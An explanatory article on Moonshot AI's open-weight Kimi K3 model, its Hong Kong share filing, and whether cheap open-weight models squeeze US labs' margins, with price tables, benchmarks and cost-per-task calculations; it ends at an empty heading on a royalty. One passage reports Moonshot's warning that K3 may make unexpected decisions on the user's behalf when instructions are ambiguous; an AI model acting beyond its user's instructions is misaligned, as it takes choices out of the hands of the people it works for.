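# Kimi K3 and the argument that cheap Chinese open-weight models squeeze US AI labs' margins

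## Kimi K3, Moonshot's share filing and the argument about US margins

Kimi K3 is a large AI model that Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released in July 2026. It writes text and code and can read images. In tests it came close to the strongest American models on sale that month, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at a lower price. Moonshot also let anyone download it. By September, when Chinese media reported that the company had applied to list its shares in Hong Kong, K3 had become the standard example in the argument that cheap, strong, downloadable models from China will turn frontier AI into a commodity and reduce what OpenAI, Anthropic and their peers earn on each sale.

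### Weights, tokens, hosts and margins

Training a language model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until its output is good. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model under the maker's licence. The usual definition of open source also requires an account of the training data, which none of sixteen notable open releases came with, according to Mozilla's survey *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The maker of a proprietary model shares its weights only with chosen partners, if anyone, and customers pay to use the model as a service. A frontier model, of either kind, is at or near the highest capability publicly available at the time.

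Providers bill by the token, a unit of text about three-quarters of an English word long, and publish a list price per million tokens. A host is a company that runs a model on its own or rented hardware and sells access to it. The maker of a proprietary model decides who may host it, but any firm with the hardware can host an open-weight model and set its own price if it accepts the licence.

Each request a provider answers costs it money for chips, power and staff. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after this serving cost, before the provider pays for research, training and sales. The analyst Ben Thompson gives a simple example in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*: a provider that spends 50 cents to generate tokens it sells for a dollar has a gross margin of 50%, at any sales volume. If the price then drops to 75 cents and the cost stays the same, the margin falls to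 33%. The dispute over K3 is about whether something like this will happen to the American labs. They currently have pricing power, the ability to charge well above serving cost without losing most customers. Commoditization would remove that power, because customers choose between interchangeable products by price.

### From release to share filing

Yang Zhilin, a former Tsinghua University professor who had worked at Meta and Google, co-founded Moonshot in early 2023. The company's Chinese name means "the dark side of the moon", after Yang's favourite Pink Floyd album, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). Moonshot's valuation has risen quickly, as the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网) reported in *Kimi启动IPO，赶在市场不再按梦想定价之前* (roughly "Kimi starts its IPO before the market stops pricing on dreams", 2026). The company was worth $300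 million after its first funding round in 2023. Its valuation rose from $10 billion to $18 billion in January and February 2026 and reached about $35 billion when a round closed on 29 July. A week later the company opened another round at $50 billion.

K3 went on sale as a service on Thursday 16 July. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and can take in a million tokens at once. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), developers in blind tests by the evaluator Arena preferred it to every leading American model for front-end coding, which produces the part of a program that users see. Lawfare noted that K3 came second in Vals AI's broader ranking and third in Artificial Analysis's, and Moonshot conceded that it "still trails the most powerful proprietary models". Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,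 had not expected a Chinese lab to come this close for at least another six months. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, the researcher Nathan Lambert put the remaining gap at perhaps three to five months, compared with earlier estimates of six to nine.

As promised, Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, eleven days after the launch. Much of the best-known commentary on K3 as an open-weight model therefore dates from before any outsider could run it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the files total 1.56 terabytes. Giving them away could spread K3 far beyond Moonshot's own computers and help it compete with American systems, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

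In July Moonshot asked its investors to approve a Hong Kong listing, which people familiar with the plan thought could come within six months. On 2 September the Chinese outlet LatePost reported that the company had filed. The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* repeated this and added that Moonshot had to unwind a corporate structure with an overseas holding company before filing. TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026) identified the document as an A1, the exchange's listing application. Because the filing is confidential, outsiders cannot yet use the accounts in a prospectus to check claims about Moonshot's costs.

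Reports differ on how much Moonshot aims to raise. China Money Network's *Moonshot Files Confidential Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) gave a target of $3 billion at a valuation of $50 billion, citing unnamed sources who warned that the terms could change. *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* (Constantin, 2026) gave a figure of $5 billion. On 10 September the South China Morning Post reported that Moonshot was considering a simultaneous listing in Shanghai. Reuters' *Chinese AI firm Moonshot to explore dual Hong Kong and Shanghai IPOs* (2026) said the aim was to raise more money and gain exposure. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026) also cited worries about a congested queue in Hong Kong. There seems to have been no news of a prospectus, an offer price or a first day of trading by early December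 2026.

Moonshot's products progressed faster than its share listing. On 11 September it made K2.8 Preview generally available, with ability close to K3's at half the price, and on 18 September K3 arrived on Amazon's platform under a revenue-sharing deal, according to *AI变天，Kimi怎么补齐“月之暗面”？* (2026) by the Chinese technology site DoNews. By November K3 had a successor, K3.1 Pro. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* compares the two designs.

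### The argument, step by step

Written out as a chain, the argument runs as follows.

1. A Chinese lab offers a model close to the frontier for much less than American frontier models cost.
2. Because the weights are open, many hosts can sell the same model, and competition among them pushes its price towards serving cost.
3. Customers can move their work to that model, or credibly threaten to.
4. OpenAI, Anthropic and other proprietary providers must cut their prices to keep those customers.
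5. Their gross margins fall.

Lower prices reduce margins only if serving costs don't fall as fast as prices. Much of the disagreement described below is about whether that condition holds.

Journalists had made most of the argument within three days of the launch. Axios asked on 16 July how long American labs could charge top prices. A day later, its *China just erased America's AI lead* argued that K3 did not need to be the best model in the world to put pressure on the labs' pricing power and valuations, because it was near the frontier, cost 40% less than Anthropic's previous flagship and could run in-house. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) added on 18 July that most corporate work does not require the smartest model, so firms can send coding chores, summaries and customer service to something cheaper and save the premium model for hard problems.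 One unnamed investor expected open models to end up with 95% of business queries.

The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* explains that almost any cloud provider can sell an open-weight model, which drives down profit margins. DeepSeek, another Chinese lab, charged $0.28 per million tokens for one of its small models, while the cheapest outside host charged $0.18, over a third less. This example shows competition between sellers of the same model, but it doesn't show that buyers of Fable 5 would accept that model as a substitute, which is a separate step in the argument about US margins.

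By the end of July, IEEE ComSoc's *Cheap Chinese AI Models* (2026), a post on an engineering society's blog, had described the threat as "commoditization of inference", inference being the running of a finished model. Vox published the fullest version of the argument, *AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026), on 30 July, and ChinaTechNews reprinted it. Investors had valued OpenAI and Anthropic at nearly a trillion dollars each, Vox explained, because the market for such systems looked vast and the enormous cost of reaching the frontier seemed to keep competitors out. In two months, however, three Chinese companies (Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba) had released models nearly as strong as the American ones and far cheaper. By this argument, if the expense of frontier research no longer keeps competitors out, competition lowers margins, and AI can be enormously useful without being very profitable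 to make.

Vox also pointed to a precedent from January 2025, when DeepSeek startled American companies with a cheap, competitive model and its app overtook ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free iPhone app. Commentators made that comparison again after K3, and Quartz's *A little-known Chinese AI startup shook Wall Street* judged the comparison slightly premature.

People in the industry said similar things. Scott's *The Chinese models just cut your vendor's price umbrella* quotes Braden Hancock of Snorkel AI, who told TechCrunch that open models of frontier quality "will place a squeeze on the margins" of the frontier companies and bring down their prices. Scott also cites Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, who objected to open models because they crush frontier margins. Agreement from someone at a frontier lab carries some weight, though a lab that wants Washington to restrict Chinese models also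 has a reason to describe the danger as large.

The September reports on the share filing had mostly moved on from the July argument. Constantin wrote about American export controls, which restrict chips but not capital, and Ruberry wrote about Moonshot's need for cash. Phoenix (凤凰网) came closest to the July argument, but its article questioned Moonshot's own valuation. Phoenix argued that leading models no longer stay scarce for long, that the price of running them keeps falling, and that users care more about whether the job gets done than which model did it. If so, owning a strong model cannot by itself justify a $50 billion valuation.

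On 21 October, the analyst Nick Patience restated the claim about American margins in a form that requires less evidence. Patience (2026) wrote in *Patience on AI* that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price". On this view, a buyer who stays with Anthropic still pays less because both sides of the negotiation know that an alternative exists. Low usage of Chinese models would then not refute the argument, and its effects would appear in American price lists and contract discounts.

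### The case against

Some critics deny that K3 is cheap in any sense that matters. Axios cautioned on launch day that K3 was no bargain by Chinese standards and was priced closer to Anthropic's mid-tier models. According to Scott, the technology writer Azeem Azhar called K3 "pressure, not displacement" and said it cost about the same per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. K3's list prices were actually between half and three-fifths of Sol's, but the objection still holds if K3 needs many more tokens to finish the same job, as Thompson says it reportedly does. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought K3 was too expensive to do the work of small open models and likely to lose to the top proprietary ones most of the time. He also placed it exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, which would mean that the development that caused alarm in July was foreseeable.

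Hardware is another difficulty for the argument. Running the most capable version of K3 takes a cluster of Nvidia chips worth several million dollars, according to Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026). Semafor concluded that K3 was rather good news for Nvidia's shareholders, while the frontier labs had more to worry about. Publishing weights allows more firms to sell a model but doesn't increase the supply of chips they need to run it.

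Thompson made the most complete opposing case, which rests on that shortage. In July 2026 demand for frontier models exceeded the computing capacity available to serve them, so Anthropic and OpenAI could charge far more than they could have with enough supply. Those high prices make Chinese models look cheap. Thompson doubts that Chinese models cost less to serve, and expects the American labs to have among the lowest costs per correct answer, because they run models of a given quality months before anyone else and use that time to make them cheaper to run.

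If AI does become a commodity, the supplier with the highest costs will be ruined, but the one with the lowest can still do well. Thompson imagines three suppliers who can each make ten units, at $10, $15 and $20 apiece, and buyers who want 25 units at $20. The price settles at $20 because the market needs some of the most expensive supplier's output. The cheapest supplier makes $10 on each unit, a gross margin of half, and the middle one makes $5. The most expensive makes nothing and eventually goes bankrupt. But if enough cheap capacity is added that nobody needs the $20 supplier, the price falls towards $15 and the cheapest supplier's margin falls towards a third.

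Thompson therefore accepts more of the argument than his dismissive tone suggests. He agrees that several models will soon do equally well on many tasks, and that American prices will fall once the labs have enough chips. Unlike Vox, he expects growth in volume to make up for the lower prices. His case rests mostly on his ranking of costs, which he infers without serving-cost figures for either side.

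Some evidence suggests that buyers do not yet treat models as interchangeable. Thompson observes that programmers tend to stay with the coding tool they started on, whether Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Z.ai, one of the Chinese labs said to be pushing prices down, raised its own prices by 83% in the first quarter of 2026 while usage grew by 400%. 凤凰网 cites this as evidence against its own argument that scarcity is disappearing.

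American labs could also change what they sell. Axios pointed out in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had stronger models on the way, which might restore some of their lead. Semafor doubted that moving faster would be enough on its own while Chinese firms allegedly train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, a practice called distillation. It suggested that the labs could instead stop selling their best models and use them to run their own software businesses.

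## What K3 costs per token and per finished task

How much cheaper K3 is than the best American models depends on whether cost is measured per token or per finished task. In July 2026, K3 cost at most three-fifths as much per token as its closest American rivals. Per finished task, it cost about half as much as one of those rivals and nearly the same as another.

### List prices at launch

Moonshot's launch post, *Kimi K3: Open Frontier Intelligence* (2026), lists three prices per million tokens: $3.00 for fresh input, $0.30 for cached input (input Moonshot has already processed and stored), and $15.00 for output. The table compares these with other list prices from that summer. Most come from The Decoder, a technology site. The Opus 4.8 prices are from its article *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. The prices for DeepSeek V4 Flash, a small model in the V4 family, come from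 Willison.

| Model | Fresh input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $0.50 | $30.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | – | $25.00 |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $0.95 | $0.16 | $4.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (0731) | $0.14 | – | $0.27 |

Fable 5 cost three and a third times as much as K3 for every kind of token, and Opus 4.8 cost two-thirds more than K3. Sonnet 5, Anthropic's mid-tier model, cost the same as K3, but The Decoder judged Sonnet 5 the weaker model.

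K3 was expensive for a Chinese model. Moonshot charged more than three times as much for fresh input as it did for K3's predecessor, K2.6, and nearly four times as much for output, but less than twice as much for cached input. Artificial Analysis, which tests models and tracks their prices, puts the median price for large open-weight models at $0.53 for input and $2.10 for output. K3 costs five to eight times as much.

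Output tokens cost more than input tokens because a model writes them one at a time. It processes all the tokens in a prompt in parallel, but for each token it writes, the chips must again fetch the model and the growing record of the conversation from memory (PitchBook, 2026). Cached input is cheap because the provider doesn't have to process it again, but it still takes up memory. OpenAI therefore began charging a fee for storing input when it launched GPT-5.6, at 1.25 times the normal input price, according to Artificial Analysis.

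### How strong K3 was at launch

The best independent evidence on K3's ability is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. In July the index combined nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, which the firm runs itself. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3 57 points, placing it third, behind Fable 5 (60) and GPT-5.6 Sol (59) and ahead of Opus 4.8 (56). The best open-weight models before K3 were Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (51) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (44).

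K3 did well on the parts of the index that resemble office work. One of them, GDPval-AA, uses tasks from 44 occupations and ranks models by Elo rating, as in chess. K3 was rated 1668, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 1600 and behind Fable 5 at 1760. By the chess formula, Fable 5 would win about 63% of direct comparisons with K3. K3 came first in a test of automating workflows in business software.

K3 won Arena's blind front-end coding test. The test measures how much developers like looking at and using a model's web pages and interfaces, but not whether the code behind them is sound or easy to maintain.

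Many of the other scores in circulation came from Moonshot. The company conceded that Fable 5 and Sol were stronger overall, but claimed in its technical report that K3 "consistently" beat the other models it tested. Its own table, which ProPakistani reprinted, has exceptions. On APEX-Agents, a test of multi-step professional work, K3 scored 37.6, below Opus 4.8 (39.4) and the older GPT-5.5 (38.5) as well as Fable 5 and Sol. Some of K3's wins were tiny, such as 34.8 against Fable 5's 34.7 on a spreadsheet test.

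The test conditions also varied from model to model. On several coding tests, Moonshot ran K3 in its own harness, Kimi Code, and took rivals' scores from public leaderboards or other companies' announcements. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and feeds the results back to it, and it can change the score considerably. In one long coding test, Fable 5 fell back to a substitute model on 35% of the tasks, which Moonshot acknowledged may have lowered Fable 5's score. Artificial Analysis independently reached a similar ranking, which supports K3's overall standing, but narrow wins in Moonshot's table are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

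### From tokens to a finished job

A customer's bill for one job is the sum of three products:

cost per task = fresh input tokens × fresh input price + cached input tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price

Suppose a programmer gives a model a coding job that takes many steps. At each step the harness sends the whole conversation back to the model, so input mounts up quickly, but most of it is text that the provider has already stored. Say that the job comes to 2 million input tokens, 90% of them cached, and 40,000 output tokens. On K3 it costs:

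- $0.60 for 200,000 tokens of fresh input at $3.00 per million
- $0.54 for 1.8 million tokens of cached input at $0.30 per million
- $0.60 for 40,000 tokens of output at $15.00 per million

The job costs $1.74 in total. Without caching it would cost $6.60, so the share of input read from the provider's cache matters as much as the list price. Moonshot reports that this share is above 90% for coding on its own service. At 80%, the job would cost $2.28, nearly a third more.

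The same job would cost $5.80 on Fable 5, $3.10 on GPT-5.6 Sol and 64 cents on K2.6. It would cost $2.90 on Opus 4.8, which charges $5 per million tokens for input and $25 for output, if cached input costs a tenth of fresh input there too. K3 could use 1.67 times as many tokens of every kind before it cost as much as Opus 4.8. If only its output grew, K3 could write about 117,000 tokens instead of 40,000 before reaching that cost.

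Companies split text into tokens differently, however. Solvimon, which sells billing software, reports in *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026) that Claude models since Opus 4.7 split the same text into roughly 30% more tokens than earlier ones. If that applied to the whole job, the $2.90 would become about $3.77. OpenAI's storage fee, if charged on all the fresh input, would raise the cost of the Sol job from $3.10 to $3.35. Moonshot now charges for storage too, according to Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing*. Solvimon gives the rate as the normal input price for five minutes and double that for an hour, so storing the 200,000 fresh tokens for an hour would add 60 cents.

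### What Artificial Analysis measured

Artificial Analysis records what each model costs to run through its index and reports a weighted average per task, which has included cached input since June. The costs below come from its K3 report and its *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026).

| Model | Index score, July 2026 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | $2.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | $1.04 |
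| Kimi K3 | 57 | $0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56 | $1.80 |
| Grok 4.5 | 54 | $0.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 51 | $0.32 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | $0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | $0.21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 | $0.04 |

K3 cost about a third as much per task as Fable 5 and about half as much as Opus 4.8, which scored a point lower than K3. The claim that K3 was strong and cheap therefore holds per task as well as per token against Anthropic's models. Its cost advantage over OpenAI's Sol was smaller per task. On the token mix of the coding job above, Sol's list prices work out 78% higher than K3's, but Sol's measured cost per task was only 11% higher. If the mix was similar in the tests, K3 must have used about 1.6 times as many tokens as Sol. Thompson's objection that K3 needs more tokens to finish a job therefore holds for OpenAI, but not for Opus 4.8, whose measured cost exceeded K3's by more than the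 list prices alone would predict.

Solvimon reports a larger cost difference, attributing to Artificial Analysis a finding that comparable tasks cost 50 to 70% more on K3 than on GPT-5.6. This may refer to Terra, the middle model of the GPT-5.6 family, which scored 55 and had list prices of $2.50 and $15, close to K3's. It can't refer to Sol, which cost more than K3.

The amount of reasoning a customer asks for can affect cost more than the choice of model. K3 launched with only its maximum reasoning setting, while Sol offered several. In *Kimi K3 released*, ndurner cites a small example, Willison's test prompt for a drawing of a pelican. It cost 25 cents on K3, compared with about 11 cents on Sol at medium effort and 49 cents at maximum. Sol could therefore have been cheaper for a customer who didn't need its maximum effort.

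American companies were already pushing down the price of models just below the frontier when K3 appeared. SpaceXAI had released Grok 4.5 on 8 July, and it scored three points less than K3 at a third of the cost. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and OpenAI's Luna arrived over the next two days, and both were cheaper than GLM-5.2, which had been the cheapest model at that level.

The Chinese models that were actually cheap came from DeepSeek. V4 Pro cost about 4% as much per task as K3, though it scored 13 points less. Around the end of July, a new version of V4 Flash narrowed the scoring gap with K3 to seven points. Willison describes an Artificial Analysis chart on which it scored 50 at roughly 2.8 cents per task, while models of similar or lower ability cost ten times as much. K3 cost more than thirty times as much as V4 Flash. People who describe Chinese AI as both nearly as good as the American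 frontier and almost free are often combining K3's scores with DeepSeek's prices.

### Longer jobs

The index averages over many tasks, some of them short. Artificial Analysis also runs AA-Briefcase, a test in which a model works through large collections of files to produce spreadsheets, presentations and mock-ups. The files are private, so labs can't easily train for the test. Artificial Analysis reported on 21 July that K3 came second to Fable 5 but cost an average of $10.57 per task, more than Opus 4.8. K3 took 83 turns per task, compared with 67 for Fable 5 and 50 for Sol.

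K3 wrote about 120,000 output tokens per task, which cost only $1.80. Most of the remaining $8.77 must have been for input. With 90% of the input cached, that amount would buy about 15 million tokens, or about 185,000 per turn. Each extra turn on such tasks means paying to send a very long conversation again, so a model that needs fewer turns can cost the same per task even at a much higher price per token.

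K3 still cost less than half as much as Fable 5, which averaged $22.30 per task on the same test, according to The Decoder. Anthropic released Opus 5 eight days after K3. Opus 5 cost $10.41 per task at its high setting, where it was rated above both Fable 5 and K3, and $17.79 at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) gave it 61 points on the main index, at a cost 26% below Fable 5's but still about twice K3's. K3's cost advantage over Anthropic disappeared within days on long office jobs but remained on the broader mix of tasks.

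### Waiting and failed attempts

The token bill doesn't include the time a customer spends waiting. K3 took an average of 56.4 minutes to finish an AA-Briefcase task, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5. The number of turns and the speed of Moonshot's service both contribute to the longer time. Artificial Analysis measured K3's output at 43 tokens per second. At that rate, the 40,000 tokens in the coding example take over 15 minutes to generate.

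On AA-Briefcase, K3 saved $11.73 per task compared with Fable 5 but took about 34 minutes longer. If an employee sits waiting for the result and their time costs the employer more than about $21 an hour, the delay costs more than K3 saves. The delay costs almost nothing if the model works overnight.

Failed attempts add to the cost. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a customer needs 1/*p* attempts on average. If each attempt costs *c* in tokens and *h* for someone to check the result, a successful job costs an average of (*c* + *h*)/*p*. Using the index costs and leaving out checking, K3 remains cheaper than Fable 5 if it succeeds at least 34% as often, and cheaper than Sol if it succeeds at least 90% as often. The more human checking a job needs, the smaller K3's percentage savings, and at $5 of checking per attempt those thresholds rise to 77% and 98%.

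K3 met 51% of the marking criteria on AA-Briefcase, compared with 56% for Fable 5 and 42% for Sol, so retries should not cancel its saving over Fable 5 on that kind of work. Its factual reliability is more doubtful. Artificial Analysis tests how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it didn't know, and K3 did so 51% of the time, up from 39% for K2.6. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) later reported a much higher rate for Sol, at 92%.

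Moonshot warned that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous, and that its output quality can become very unstable if a customer switches to it from another model mid-session. This instability makes it harder to save money by starting a job on an expensive model and finishing it on K3. Moonshot's warnings give some support to Axios's caution on launch day that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably the model handled real work.

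### The comparison in late 2026

Moonshot replaced K3 as its top model on 23 October with K3.1 Pro, which costs a third less per token. American prices had moved by then as well. Solvimon checked these list prices on 25 November:

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 |
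| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| Grok 4.7 | $2.00 | $6.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off-peak | $0.66 | $1.98 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, peak | $1.32 | $3.96 |

K3.1 Pro costs a quarter as much per token as the two most expensive American models, a wider gap than K3 had in July. But OpenAI and Anthropic now each sell a model at the same price as K3.1 Pro. For large jobs that can wait, OpenAI is cheaper because it takes 50% off, while Moonshot takes 40% off. With these discounts, GPT-6.2 Sol costs $1.00 per million input tokens and $5.00 per million output tokens, compared with $1.20 and $6.00 for K3.1 Pro. Moonshot is cheaper for very long prompts, because OpenAI doubles its input price above 272,000 tokens and Moonshot charges the same rate at any length.

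Moonshot also closed the K2 series, its cheapest older models, to new users on 31 October and plans to retire it by the end of December. Solvimon points out that customers still on K2.6 will have to move to the K3 series. Even K3.1 Pro costs about twice as much as K2.6 for input and two and a half times as much for output.

Comparing costs per task over time is difficult because Artificial Analysis keeps replacing the tests in its index with harder ones. The measured cost of Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September, was $3.76 per task on 1 September and $7.63 on 9 September, after the index changed version. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* now lists $10.85. K3's July figure of 94 cents therefore isn't comparable with any current figure.

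K3.1 Pro scores 46 points on the current index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi*, and appears to cost $3.68 per task. A faster version finishes in 16 minutes instead of 39 and seems to cost only 20% more. Moonshot doubles the price of fresh input and output for this version, but the total rises less because the price of cached input stays the same. The leading American models score much higher, with Fable 5.2 at 65 points in Artificial Analysis' *Anthropic* and GPT-6.2 Astra at 62 in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI*.

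Costs for two slightly older American models give a rough idea of the price gap, if Artificial Analysis measured them on the same version. Fable 5.1 scores 50 at $10.85 per task, so K3.1 Pro does nearly as well for a third of the cost. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists OpenAI's model as scoring 57 at $6.24 per task with maximum effort. At its lowest setting, the model costs $1.42 per task. As in July, Moonshot has a clear price advantage over Anthropic's top model and a much less certain one over OpenAI's range.

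OpenAI has since improved its position. On 17 November Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol made up most of the cost-per-task frontier, the set of models that only a more expensive model can outscore. A customer who finds Anthropic too expensive can therefore often save money by moving to OpenAI, so some of the pressure on Anthropic's prices that commentators attribute to Chinese models must come from OpenAI.

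## Whether open weights put a ceiling on prices

Most of the prices compared so far are what makers charge for their own models. Because Moonshot published K3's weights, other companies can host and sell it too. The argument about US margins assumes that competition among these hosts pushes its price down towards the cost of running it. By late November, the cheapest host charged about 60% less than Moonshot for a typical coding job, but many others still charged the same as Moonshot.

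### How hosts compete

Economists call this mechanism Bertrand competition, after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who described it in 1883. Suppose two hosts each spend $6 per million output tokens to serve the same model, and both charge $10. They split the customers. If one host drops its price to $9.90, it takes all the customers and earns nearly twice as much. The other host then does better by charging $9.80, and so on. The price stops falling at $6, because below that both would sell at a loss. If the hosts' costs differ, say $6 and $8, the lower-cost host can take the whole market at just under $8.

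The price that hosts charge for an open-weight model limits what the maker of a better proprietary model can charge, though the maker can still charge more than the hosts do. If the open-weight model does a job for *p*, and a buyer thinks the better model's result is worth *v* more, the buyer will pay at most *p* + *v* for it. When hosts cut *p* by a dollar, that maximum also falls by a dollar. If a buyer sees no difference between the models, *v* is zero, and the proprietary maker has to match the hosts' price or lose the sale.

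Tom's Hardware's *Moonshot AI releases weights for Kimi-K3* applied a strong version of this reasoning to OpenAI and Anthropic, arguing that almost anyone with decent AI chips could now compete with them directly. The price will only fall all the way to serving cost under certain conditions:

- New hosts can enter the market freely.
- Hosts have spare chips. A host whose chips are all busy gains nothing by undercutting, because it can't serve the customers it would win.
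- Customers regard the hosts' services as identical.
- Hosts owe the maker nothing on each sale.

K3 meets none of these conditions completely.

### What it takes to run K3

K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, less than 4%, for any one token. Most of the model consists of 896 blocks of parameters called experts. For each token, K3 selects 16 of these and adds two shared experts that it always uses, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks models on different chips. This design saves arithmetic but not memory, because K3 may select any of the other experts for the next token.

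Moonshot stores most of K3's parameters in four bits each. At that size, the parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes, but the download is 1.56 terabytes because Moonshot stores some parts more precisely. Dell lists its XE9780 server with Nvidia B300 chips as compatible with K3. The server's eight chips have a little over two terabytes of memory in total, so the weights fit on a single machine.

Moonshot recommends hosting K3 on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. Generating each token requires fetching parameters from memory, so a host saves money when one fetch serves many customers. Each K3 token uses only one in 56 of the selectable experts, so a host needs 56 tokens in progress at once for each expert to have one to work on, on average, and 5,600 for each to have a hundred. A busy host with many chips can reach those numbers, but a host with few customers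 spends money on fetches that serve hardly anyone. Small firms can enter this market, but they have trouble matching the costs of large ones.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the cost of processing fresh input, which is one part of the serving cost. A model performs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so K3 needs about 208 billion per token. A B300 can do roughly 4.5 quadrillion operations per second at eight-bit precision. If a host gets 30% of that in practice and pays $4 an hour for the chip, one chip processes about 6,500 tokens of fresh input per second. That costs 17 cents per million tokens, and Moonshot charges $3.00, so fresh input looks very profitable at Moonshot's price, although very long prompts need extra computation. The cost of output can't be estimated as simply because it depends heavily on traffic.

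The $4 is also what the chip could earn elsewhere. A host can rent its chips out or use them for another model, so it has no reason to sell K3 for less than those alternatives would bring in. When chips are scarce, their rent is high, which raises the lowest price at which anyone will serve K3. The shortage Thompson describes therefore weakens the ceiling even when many companies hold the weights.

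### When a company should run K3 itself

A customer who finds every host too expensive can run the model on rented chips. At the same assumed rent, 64 accelerators cost $256 an hour, or about $43,000 a week. The coding job in the previous section, with 2 million input tokens and 40,000 output tokens, costs $1.74 at Moonshot's prices. Renting chips is cheaper than buying from Moonshot above about 24,700 such jobs a week, or 50 billion tokens. The cheapest host charges 67 cents for the job, so renting is cheaper than that host only above about 64,000 jobs a week.

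Halving the rent would halve both thresholds. A single eight-chip server would lower them by a factor of eight, if it could keep up with the work. But the calculation leaves out engineers' salaries and assumes the jobs arrive evenly. A company whose staff work 40 hours a week would have to fit its 24,700 jobs into those hours, more than ten a minute, and pay for idle chips during the other 128.

Analysts quoted in Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* (2026) expected few customers to run K3 on their own infrastructure because of the computing cost. A few very large users could, and they can use that option when negotiating with a host. Most buyers depend on competition between hosts to keep prices down, and Moonshot's licence restricts that competition.

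### What the licence restricts

The licence on Moonshot AI's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* page has special rules for "Model as a Service", which means giving outsiders access to a model in a way that lets them meaningfully control its inputs, parameters or training data. A company offering this service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3 if it and its affiliates have taken in more than $20 million in any twelve consecutive months. Tom's Hardware wrote that people could run K3 and charge for it "with few restrictions", which is true of most users but not of most hosts.

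The $20 million limit counts all revenue, so a large cloud company exceeds it before selling any K3 tokens. Interconnected's *Kimi’s Tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low" and notes that almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. The rule also covers modified versions of K3, so a host can't avoid it by slightly retraining the model and renaming it.

Several uses need no agreement:

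- A company of any size can run K3 for its own staff.
- A software maker can build K3 into a finished product, such as a tool for reviewing contracts. If the product has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, it must prominently display the name "Kimi K3".
- An intermediary can pass requests on to a model that someone else hosts.
- Anyone can use K3 through Moonshot's own products or its certified partners.

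The first exemption lets cloud companies earn money from K3 without paying Moonshot, by renting out chips instead of selling tokens. An Amazon guide, reposted as HKU SPACE's *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS*, describes two ways to set up the model on machines rented from Amazon. A customer who does this for internal work owes Moonshot nothing.

Moonshot's earlier models came with easier terms. The K2 licence of July 2025 added only the display rule to a standard permissive licence (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). Amazon began offering K2.5 as a managed service in February 2026 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models*, 2026). Microsoft followed with K2.6 in April, two days after the model's release (Savage, *Introducing Kimi K2.6 in Microsoft Foundry*, 2026).

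K3 reached Microsoft's customers through Fireworks, a specialist host. TechNode's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported on 30 July that Fireworks ran the model while Microsoft handled purchasing, billing and user accounts. This looks like the kind of relaying that the licence exempts, in which case only Fireworks needed an agreement. Microsoft warns on its *FW-Kimi-K3* page of two drawbacks for cautious buyers: customer data leaves Microsoft's systems, and the usual commitments about where data is processed don't apply.

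### The 30% royalty

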